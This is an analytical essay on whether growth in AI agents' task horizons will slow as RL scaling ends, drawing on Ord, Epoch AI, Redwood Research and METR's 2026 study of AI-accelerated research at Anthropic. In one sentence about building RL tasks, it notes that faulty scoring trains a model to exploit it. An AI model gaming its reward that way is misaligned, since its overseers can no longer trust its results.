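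Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* compares two charts that OpenAI published with o1. Both plot o1's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, against compute on a logarithmic scale. Using 100 times as much inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The RL line is half as steep, so a rise from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL compute.

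Later models fitted this pattern. On another version of AIME, a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute across o1 and o3 raised the score from 26% to 88%. The o1 model needed about three times as many tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) to match o3, which had ten times as much RL. Tenfold more RL therefore improved performance about as much as threefold more inference.

To compare RL with pre-training, Ord used two earlier estimates that 100 times as much training improves performance about as much as 1,000 times as much inference. Since RL needs twice as many factors of ten as inference for the same gain, it takes about a million times as much RL to match a 100-fold increase in pre-training, which is roughly the step from one GPT generation to the next.

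Whitfill and colleagues' estimate of how horizons depend on compute implies that 100 times as much effective compute makes a horizon about eight times as long, which is about three doublings. If a million-fold increase in RL has the same effect, each tenfold increase adds about half a doubling.

| RL growth | Doublings a year from RL | Doubling time, if everything else still adds 1.7 a year |
|---|---|---|
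| 10-fold every four months | 1.5 | 3.7 months |
| 4-fold a year | 0.3 | 6 months |

The first row is close to the pace METR has measured since 2024, so the RL scale-up is about the right size to explain the whole speed-up. The second row shows the pace that should follow after parity. The match is partly luck, because the exponent comes from models trained mostly without RL and the RL estimate comes from mathematics problems. The table also assumes that pre-training and better methods contribute as much as they did before 2024. If pre-training has stalled, as Ord believes, horizons would grow more slowly than their pre-2024 pace once the RL boost ended.

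Ord estimated that by October 2025 developers had scaled RL up about a million-fold while no more than doubling the cost of training. Once RL costs as much as the rest of training, the next tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total cost by 5.5, and after that the total rises almost as fast as RL does. He expected at most one more tenfold increase. Scaling RL up another million-fold from Grok 4's level would take about a million data centres the size of xAI's and five years of the world's electricity.

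Ord attributes the poor returns partly to how little a model learns per operation in RL. In pre-training, a model gets feedback on every token, whereas in RL it may get one score for a long attempt. By his estimate, RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information for the same compute. A commenter on the forum version of *How well does RL scale?* objected that a constant inefficiency would move the line on Ord's chart sideways without making it less steep. For the line to flatten, the returns would have to worsen as training went on. That could happen if attempts get longer during training. If their length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, compute grows with the square of the steps, so 100 times as much compute allows only ten times as many steps.

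Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) disputes the estimate itself. Ord read the slopes from a handful of points on OpenAI's o1 charts, and OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis. The slope also depends on the training method, and in a smaller study of RL scaling, one method gave more than twice the slope of another. Doubling the slope cuts the 10,000-fold requirement to 100-fold. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small expense, and that better methods and more varied tasks have probably raised the returns since.

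In the forum discussion, another commenter expected the next thousand-fold increase in RL to bring at least as much benefit as the last one, but agreed that it would take longer. Progress could therefore still slow, because even if each tenfold increase adds the same amount of capability, the increases come less often after parity. Doubling the returns to RL in the table above would shorten the later doubling time from six months to about five. So even if Ord's estimate is far off, progress would slow somewhat unless better methods keep making RL more efficient as fast as developers used to add compute.

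Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* notes that o1 improved greatly on its likely predecessor, GPT-4o, without using much more training compute, and calls the change a major algorithmic innovation. If new methods and better training data also produced most of the later gains, the share of compute devoted to RL matters much less. SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* argues that compute is important. OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same GPT-4o base model, so 18 months of gains came from RL and other training after pre-training. But RL compute and RL methods both changed over that period, so these gains don't show how much each contributed. SemiAnalysis adds that OpenAI has now fixed its pre-training problems, which would give it a second source of growth as RL slows.

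### Longer reasoning at run time

RL can help a model give better answers with the same amount of reasoning and make good use of much more reasoning. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord separated these two effects by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was its base model. He drew a line through the reasoning model's scores at different lengths of reasoning and measured how far below that line the older model's score fell at the length it used. That gap is the improvement with reasoning length held fixed, and the rest of the improvement comes from reasoning for longer.

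| Benchmark | Gain at the same length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (school competition mathematics) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (practice competition papers) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the MATH questions, the new model's longest chains of reasoning were about 30 times as long as the older model's. Epoch AI's researchers had earlier attributed about half the gain to RL and half to longer reasoning, but they compared the models with reasoning switched off. Ord points out that even then the new model wrote about twice as much as the old one, so some of the gain they credited to RL came from length.

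This is good evidence about the first step to reasoning models, but it covers only one pair of models and three sets of short questions, and it doesn't establish what drove later gains. Ord calls for comparing generations of reasoning models, which would require data that only the developers have. Unlike a model answering an exam question, METR's agents also run programs, read the results and try again. Some of their tasks can't be finished in a few steps, however capable the model is.

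Ord expects cost to become a barrier if later gains also come mostly from longer reasoning. Training is a one-time expense that a company can spread over all its customers, while inference costs rise with every query. In his example, consumers who pay about $1 a day for AI would have to pay about $1,000 a day for a thousand-fold increase in inference, and he doubts that most would pay more than $10.

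Companies developing AI are a different kind of customer, because inference could become considerably more expensive before they cut back. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, the median answers to two separate questions were 30% of their team's compute and 40% of its headcount. The median researcher's agents already cost $2,400 a day, which is more than a day's work by a person at $150 an hour, although the agents may do many tasks for that money.

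### Is the cost per task rising faster than the horizon?

In February 2026, Ryan Greenblatt replied to Ord in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that agents can cost more to run without becoming less efficient. A task that takes a person twice as long usually takes an agent more tokens too. If the agent's cost and the task length both double, the agent still costs the same fraction of what a person would be paid for the task. This growth can continue indefinitely, and is unsustainable only if that fraction keeps rising.

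Greenblatt expects each model to have a range of task lengths over which its cost rises roughly in step with a person's, with extra compute helping less and less on longer tasks. A better model can extend that range or make more use of compute beyond it, and only the second depends on spending a larger fraction of human cost. He suspected that most progress in 2025 came from extending the range, with exceptions such as the systems that won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. His charts illustrate the distinction with invented data, so they don't show which kind of progress occurred.

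Greenblatt suggests that in some easily checked fields, doubling the horizon through inference alone might take eight times as much compute. Each doubling would make the agent four times as expensive relative to a person. An agent that starts at 1/32 of human cost would match human cost after two and a half doublings, or about nine months at the recent pace.

Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, had looked for a rise in December 2025 using a chart that METR published with its GPT-5 results. The chart gives the horizon each model reaches at different levels of spending. He divided the spending by the horizon to get an hourly cost, and compared it with $120 an hour for a human engineer:

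- Grok 4 cost $0.40 an hour at its most efficient point, but $13 when its horizon stopped growing;
- GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour at a horizon of 45 minutes and $120 at two hours;
- o3 cost $40 an hour at best and $350 at its full horizon of an hour and a half.

Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, which Ord called "moderate evidence" that hourly costs were rising exponentially. He was puzzled that OpenAI's models were so much more expensive than the others. He thought their true costs might be several times lower, because METR had estimated those costs from o1's prices.

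Redwood Research later found a more basic problem with the method. A model's measured horizon depends partly on its successes at tasks much longer than the horizon, so the budget has to cover those expensive runs. Dividing that budget by the shorter horizon gives an hourly cost that the agent doesn't incur on typical tasks. For GPT-5, the method in effect divides the price of a four-hour task by a horizon of 1.6 hours. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29.

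Redwood Research also recalculated the trend with a spending limit, counting a run as a success only if it cost less than a set fraction of human wages. Even with the limit at 1/32 of human wages, horizons still doubled about every three months. This analysis is stronger evidence than Ord's chart because it covers more models and directly tests whether progress would have continued at low cost. The costs are estimated from token counts and list prices, but an error that affected all models equally wouldn't change the doubling time.

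The cost of reaching a given level of performance is also falling, which further reduces the burden of inference spending. To answer about 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, o4-mini needed 43 million tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or fivefold a year. Epoch AI very roughly estimates the general decline at five- to tenfold a year, but warns that small, cheap models may do better on benchmarks than in practice.

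Higher inference spending therefore explains much of the first jump to reasoning models. There is little sign that rising costs relative to human labor have sustained the trend since, so the case for a coming slowdown depends on RL training.

### Can developers build enough long tasks?

RL needs tasks as well as compute, and Epoch AI warned in 2025 that developers might struggle to find, write or generate enough suitable problems. A model learns most from tasks it sometimes completes. If it always succeeds or always fails, the score doesn't show what to change. For a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, many of the most useful tasks would take a person about a working week.

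As tasks get longer, the time each attempt takes starts to limit RL training. Microsoft's small RL run for Phi-4-reasoning had 90 rounds. In each round the model made eight attempts at each of 64 problems, for a total of about 46,000 attempts across all rounds. Suppose a developer wanted to run the same number of rounds on long tasks, using an agent that works five times as fast as a person and costs 1/32 as much as a person paid $150 an hour.

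| Human time for the task | Time for one attempt | 90 rounds, one after another | Cost of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 12 minutes | 18 hours | $0.2 million |
| 40 hours | 8 hours | 30 days | $9 million |
| 400 hours | 80 hours | 300 days | $90 million |

A company with billions to spend on research can afford RL at this scale, but later rounds have to wait for earlier ones, and more chips don't make a single attempt much shorter. At the current pace, the horizon would go from 40 hours to 400 in about a year, and even this modest amount of RL would then take most of another year.

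Developers can save time by updating the model before the slowest attempts finish, starting attempts from a saved point halfway through a project, or scoring intermediate results instead of waiting for the end. They can also train mainly on shorter tasks and hope the skills carry over. Scoring intermediate results works well for software, where each part may have its own tests. It is harder for a research project, where nobody may know until the end whether the first week's work was useful.

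Longer tasks also provide less feedback for the same compute. If agents need ten times as much compute for tasks ten times as long, and training compute grows fivefold a year while horizons grow tenfold, developers can run only half as many full-length attempts each year. A fivefold annual fall in inference costs would more than make up for this, but the fall Epoch AI describes is for a fixed level of capability, and developers do RL on their newest and largest models.

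Training tasks are in one respect easier to build than METR's, because nobody has to complete them to measure how long they take. They need only a starting point and a reliable way to score the result. Large software projects often come with tests that a new version has to pass. No comparable test exists for choosing a promising line of research, so a shortage of tasks would probably affect judgment first and programming last.

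Models can also help build tasks by setting up the software, writing tests and producing many variations of a good problem. A developer can then discard any variation that a model always or never solves. The evaluations that models designed for METR weren't useful, but individual training tasks don't have to be as good as evaluations, because a model can still learn from a large number of mediocre ones. Faulty scoring is a greater danger than mediocre tasks, because RL will train the model to exploit it.

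A shortage of RL tasks doesn't seem to have held developers back yet. Epoch AI wrote in February 2026 that better and more varied RL tasks were probably a large part of recent progress. According to Infobae, METR found no evidence in its assessment of Anthropic of a major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months. METR said it wasn't confident in this conclusion because its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the assessment.

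### A slowdown forecast for 2026 or 2027

The February 2026 forum post *METR Time Horizons* used figures from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) to estimate that horizons were doubling every 3.5 months, or growing tenfold a year. Its best guess was that RL scaling would last "probably not much more than another year", so growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. In its worked example, the slowdown begins in 2026 and the seven-month doubling time has fully returned by 2027. Two years at the faster pace would still leave horizons about ten times as long as they would otherwise have been.

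In the post's other possible outcome, progress would speed up if models became useful enough to accelerate research. The author expected 2026 to provide substantial evidence. It seems to have provided less than hoped, based on a comparison of three paths from Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025. The middle row assumes that the number of doublings per year fell steadily through 2026.

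| Path | Horizon in September 2026 | Horizon at the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 3.5 months throughout | 34 hours | 790 hours |
| Slowing to seven months by the end of 2026 | 26 hours | 130 hours |
| Doubling every seven months from the start | 13 hours | 65 hours |

GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon of 40 hours is above all three paths, and far above the last. But the first two paths were only 0.4 doublings apart in September, which is less than the uncertainty about Opus 4.5's horizon alone. If Opus 4.5's true horizon was about 12 hours, the top of METR's interval, then reaching 40 hours took 1.7 doublings at more than five months each, which would be a partial slowdown.

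The 3.6-month doubling time reported for METR's November update can't settle the question either. Suppose horizons had doubled every 3.5 months through 2024 and 2025 and then slowed during 2026 as in the middle row. A straight line fitted to evenly spaced models from January 2024 to November 2026 would still give a doubling time of 3.6 months, because most of the models came before the slowdown.

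A commenter on the post noticed that the 80% horizon had grown quickly while developers scaled up RL but seemed to have returned to its earlier, slower slope after o3 was released in April 2025. Another replied that the 50% horizon showed no clear slowdown and preferred to wait for more models before judging. Later results supported that caution, as the record 80% horizon doubled about every 3.9 months between March 2025 and May 2026.

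The results are harder to reconcile with Ord's estimates than with the forecast's dates. From Opus 4.5 to GPT-6 Astra, the reported horizon doubled about 2.9 times in just over nine months, compared with 1.3 times on the old trend. Ord expected one more cheap tenfold increase in RL, which by the calculation above is worth half a doubling. Together, the old trend and that increase leave more than one doubling unexplained. RL may have become more efficient, pre-training may have recovered, or AI may have helped with research. Some of the difference may also be measurement error, since METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes TH1.1 as "nearly saturated" and the suite has since changed.

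None of these explanations rules out a slowdown in 2027. If better RL methods made up for slower growth in RL compute, they may have postponed the slowdown by only a year. The first two paths in the table will be 1.7 doublings apart by mid-2027 and 2.6 apart by the end of the year. A record horizon near 240 hours in mid-2027 would be strong evidence that the faster pace had outlasted the RL scale-up. One near 70 hours would suggest the forecast was right, provided METR still has enough difficult tasks to tell the two apart.

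## AI systems speeding up AI research

If growth in compute and RL slows, researchers will have to find better methods faster for horizons to keep doubling every few months. AI systems already help them do so. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. In a software feedback loop, better AI speeds up the research that leads to still better AI, through gains in methods, data and code that don't need more chips.

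AI systems can speed up AI research as assistants, with people still in charge. Anthropic reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without human help, and writes that it hasn't reached that point. Task horizons could start growing faster long before then. How much faster depends on whether AI's help raises the pace of research once or keeps raising it.

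### When a speed-up feeds itself

Researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each further gain takes more research. Suppose each doubling of the horizon takes c times as much research as the one before, while the amount of research a company gets done per month grows by a factor u. Each doubling then takes c/u times as long as the last:

r = c/u

The doubling time keeps shrinking only while u is larger than c, meaning that each gain in AI ability raises research output by more than it raises the resources needed for the next gain.

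More compute and staff also raise research output, so u is the product of AI's contribution, a, and the contribution of everything else, b. The compute model of Whitfill and colleagues in effect sets a to 1, which excludes the loop.

Suppose c is 1.5, and compute and staff together raise research output 1.5-fold every four months, or about 3.4-fold a year. Without help from AI, research output grows as fast as the research needed for each doubling, so horizons double every four months. The table shows what happens if AI also raises research output with each doubling.

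| AI's contribution per doubling (a) | Doubling time if compute and staff keep growing | Each doubling compared with the last if they stop growing |
|---|---|---|
| none (1) | stays at 4 months | 1.5 times as long |
| 1.1-fold | settles at 3.1 months | 1.36 times as long |
| 1.22-fold | settles at 2 months | 1.23 times as long |
| 1.5-fold | keeps falling | equally long |
| 1.6-fold | keeps falling | 0.94 times as long |

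A weak loop shortens the doubling time for a while and then stops, because shorter doublings leave less time for compute and staff to grow. When a is below c, the doubling time settles at

4 months × (1 − ln a / ln c)

An AI contribution of 1.1 would cut the doubling time on METR's chart by almost a quarter. But if compute and staff stopped growing, each doubling would take over a third longer than the last. The feedback loop can sustain itself only if a is at least as large as c. A paper presented in METR's *Notes* in July 2026 models whether feedback could be that strong.

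A one-time speed-up shortens the doubling time only temporarily if improvements get harder to find. Suppose a new coding agent doubles research output and then never improves. In the example, the next doubling takes only 2.2 months, but the company also reaches the harder improvements sooner, so the fifth doubling takes 3.4 months and later ones approach four months. Horizons stay about 1.7 doublings, or seven months, ahead of where they would have been without the agent. If improvements didn't get harder to find, the doubling time would fall once and stay at its new level.

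### METR's study inside Anthropic

METR's staff spent 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, investigating how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. They published their report on 5 November. Zvi, who quotes it at length, lists what Anthropic let them see:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models, including scores on AECI, the company's own version of the ECI;
- past gains in the efficiency of pre-training and RL, and figures for training compute;
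- staff numbers, and records of who contributed to which advances;
- the amount of code staff produced, spending on AI agents, and internal surveys.

They also held about 15 interviews with key staff. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information that it considered too sensitive.

Anthropic's AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR thinks that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Infobae reports that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty.

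This was more than some close observers had expected. According to Zvi, Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's summary, gives METR's reasons for surprise. Research has diminishing returns and depends on growing compute, so a clear acceleration would probably require remarkable growth in some other input. METR is confident that training compute didn't start growing faster, which makes AI assistance an obvious candidate for that input.

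Estimates of the speed-up rose through the autumn. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document released with the model in September, gave at least 1.5. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7, and METR arrived at 1.9 by including newer unreleased models. A feedback loop could explain the rise, but so could noise, because the estimates draw on much of the same data and all lie within METR's interval.

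An average of 1.9 also fits quite different histories. Anthropic's pace could have jumped to 1.9 times the old rate in October 2025 and stayed there, or it could have climbed evenly from the old rate then to 2.8 times that rate a year later. METR says its estimate might be too low, partly because there are recent signs that some growth rates have increased further.

The public can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the roughly 100-page report, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions and disclose when they depended on withheld evidence. METR concedes that readers have to rely on its judgment more than is ideal, and that researchers at both organisations are very unsure how to fit the evidence together.

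Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defends them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and might provide "a roadmap for others to go faster". Naam calls the redactions irresponsible, given how much OpenAI has published.

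METR doesn't accept payment for this work, though AI companies give it access to their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Its independence makes the conclusions more credible than a company's own claims would be, but its team disagreed about them. The speed-up is better supported than the 80% attributed to AI, because it comes from benchmark scores and a published interval. The 80% depends much more on evidence that outsiders haven't seen.

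### From index growth to doubling time

METR's result concerns an index, so converting it to a doubling time requires an assumption. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. If each AECI point still corresponds to the same proportional increase in horizon as before, an index that rises 1.9 times as fast means that horizons double in about 53% of the time.

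| Growth of the index compared with before | Doubling time, starting from 4 months |
|---|---|
| 1.3-fold (low end of METR's judgment) | 3.1 months |
| 1.5-fold (low end of the 95% interval) | 2.7 months |
| 1.9-fold (central estimate) | 2.1 months |
| 2.8-fold (high end of the 95% interval) | 1.4 months |

These doubling times are illustrative, not measured. If horizons doubled every 2.1 months, they would grow about 52-fold a year, compared with tenfold at the 3.6-month doubling time reported for METR's November update.

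Part of the difference between 2.1 and 3.6 months comes from averaging the old pace with the new one. If horizons doubled every four months until October 2025 and every 2.1 months after that, a line fitted to evenly spaced models from January 2024 to November 2026 would give a doubling time of about three months. METR's study also covers a single company, whereas the trend in horizons follows the best models from any developer, and other developers may not have sped up as much.

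Unreleased models could explain some of the rest. METR calls three of them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. A trend based on released models would exclude all three. But if Anthropic delayed every release equally, the public trend would be later and just as steep. The delay would have to grow by about five months a year for horizons to double every 2.1 months inside the company and every 3.6 months in public.

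Including the newest unreleased models also raised the estimate only slightly, from 1.7 to 1.9, which shortens the implied doubling time from 2.4 months to 2.1. Unreleased models therefore can't be the main explanation unless the earlier estimate already relied heavily on them.

Naam argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the leading developers. METR also accepts that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the company's task horizons had been doubling every seven months, a 1.9-fold speed-up would shorten the doubling time to 3.7 months, almost exactly the pace reported for the whole field.

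Anthropic's results on METR's tasks don't fit this explanation well. The 50% horizon doubled about every four months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 that November. Opus 4.5's horizon was also twice that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August. So Anthropic was not slow or far behind in software when the acceleration began. It could still have been catching up in other fields that count towards the index, such as mathematics.

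The gap could also exist because the index and the horizon are only loosely linked. If each doubling of the horizon now took 8.5 index points instead of five, an index rising 1.9 times as fast would be consistent with horizons doubling every 3.6 months. The two measures agree fairly well on the current level. Naam describes a chart in which Benjamin Todd, who founded 80,000 Hours, uses AECI to estimate that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. That is close to the horizon of a working week reported for GPT-6 Astra, although a match at one moment doesn't show that the two measures grow together.

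According to METR, AECI favours tasks that a program can verify, so it might overstate progress on other work, but it has also sometimes grown more slowly than models' practical effects. On OpenAI's internal research tasks, progress has been closer to the slower estimates than to the 2.1-month estimate.

Averaging, and the fact that some figures cover one company while others cover the whole field, are probably enough to explain why most of the figures differ. If the acceleration at Anthropic is real and other developers share it, the public trend should steepen as companies release models from the second half of 2026.

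### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

The baseline in METR's comparison begins in March 2024, about a year before Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Epoch AI found that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. If Anthropic's pace doubled with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and then held steady, its pace after October 2025 would be about 1.4 times the baseline average. If its pace tripled, it would be about 1.7 times the average. Part of the apparent speed-up in late 2025 could therefore come from the earlier move to reasoning models. The effect would be smaller if reasoning also brought an immediate jump in scores, since the jump would raise the baseline's average pace.

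METR accepts that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025 and thinks that AI's share has grown since. Before METR's study, Benjamin Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that a recent jump in benchmark results might come from an unusually large increase in training compute that developers couldn't keep repeating. METR's data count against this explanation for the year as a whole, because the growth of training compute didn't speed up.

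According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, but they leave open how much of the gain came from AI. METR's finding about training compute doesn't resolve that question, because a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. METR names non-AI factors in Anthropic's research as a reason it might have overestimated.

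The two explanations, growing inputs and AI assistance, may partly overlap. When Anthropic spends more on running AI agents for its researchers, the spending counts as both. The distinction still matters for the future, because a burst of spending acts like a one-time speed-up. In the earlier example, compute and staff raise research output 3.4-fold a year. To keep horizons growing 1.9 times as fast without AI's help, they would have to raise it tenfold a year.

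Unchanged growth in training compute also means that the whole acceleration has to come from better methods and data. Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, and better methods used to multiply effective compute by a further 3.5 a year, as Whitfill and colleagues estimate. For effective compute to grow 1.9 times as fast on a log scale, methods would have to improve about 46-fold a year, which is roughly three times as fast as before on the same scale. Across the wide interval that Whitfill and colleagues give for past progress, the required speedup in methods ranges from 2.3 to 4 times.

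In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff using the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, The Indian Express reports. A few months earlier, staff using Claude Mythos 5 had put the gain at about six times. METR regards the polls as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and an individual's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

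There are good reasons to be cautious about self-reported gains from AI. In a randomised trial of early-2025 AI tools, software developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, but believed it made them faster (METR, 2025). In May 2026, METR also criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, its wording and its coarse questions (METR, 2026). Reported gains outside Anthropic are much smaller. In a survey of 349 technical workers described in METR's *Featured Research*, the median estimate was that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2, and METR doubts even this estimate.

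"Productivity" is also ambiguous. After Anthropic reported a fourfold gain from Mythos Preview, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gave the claim a straightforward meaning, that Anthropic would be equally happy if its technical staff lost their AI tools but could do four hours of work in every hour. The rest of the title says that such a gain would radically shorten the author's timelines. Finishing a coding job in a quarter of the time is a much smaller gain if coding is only part of someone's day.

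Code output gives a less subjective estimate. Kwa (2026) argues that an eightfold increase in code implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher achieves. In a simple model, a researcher's total output is multiplied by 8 raised to the power of the share of work spent on coding, so a share of one third gives a factor of 2 and a share of one half gives 2.8. The argument assumes that the code is as good and as concise as before 2025, which may well be wrong, since agents can produce long programs with almost no effort. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

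If Kwa's lower bound is close to the truth, AI assistance probably isn't enough to make methods improve three times as fast, and other causes must have contributed more than METR thinks. AI assistance could be enough if the staff polls are even half right. The published evidence doesn't show which estimate is more accurate, but the withheld evidence may.

### Experiments as a bottleneck

AI can write code and suggest ideas quickly, but researchers still have to train models to find out whether the ideas work. Suppose AI makes staff 12 times as fast while experiments take as long as before. If experiments originally took half of an average project's time, the project would finish only 1.8 times as fast, and speeding up staff further could never make it more than twice as fast.

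A 12-fold gain in staff productivity could make research three times as fast only if experiments had taken up no more than about 27% of the original time. Doubling staff productivity again, to 24-fold, would then raise research output by only 10%. In the example with c = 1.5, the next doubling of the horizon needs 50% more research, so gains of 10% each time would be far too small for the loop to sustain itself. The horizon's doubling time would drift back from 2.1 months to about three months, even with compute and staff still growing.

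AI can also reduce the number of experiments a project needs. A good assistant might predict which ideas will fail, test an idea on a smaller model first, or get more work from the same chips. METR, which had data on how efficiently Anthropic uses its chips, found no major obstacle in the next 12 months in compute for either experiments or training. From this it infers a significant risk that progress will speed up further.

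This is the most direct answer to the bottleneck objection so far, but METR isn't confident in it, and Zvi notes that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public report. Even without a bottleneck, progress can fail to accelerate if research output grows no faster than the amount of research needed for the next gain.

People could be the tighter limit. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them, and by McCandlish's summary, METR thinks AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. METR's NanoGPT experiment is consistent with this, since agents working alone found only small improvements. Newer models may do better. According to The Decoder, Anthropic says Claude Opus 5 wastes less effort on dead ends and needs 26% fewer computing steps on average. METR sees some signs that fully autonomous contributions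 will soon play a larger role.

Forecasts of when AI will take over the remaining human work in AI research differ by years. Zvi quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. According to METR, Kwa predicted in February, before METR's study, that AI research would be 99% automated in about 2032, using a simple eight-parameter model. If Todd is right, staff time will soon stop limiting research, and how much AI speeds up AI research will depend mostly on how much it can learn from each experiment.

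METR's 12 months could be a severe test of that. If horizons double every 2.1 months, they would double almost six times in a year. By the end of that year, each doubling in the example would take about ten times as much research as it does now.
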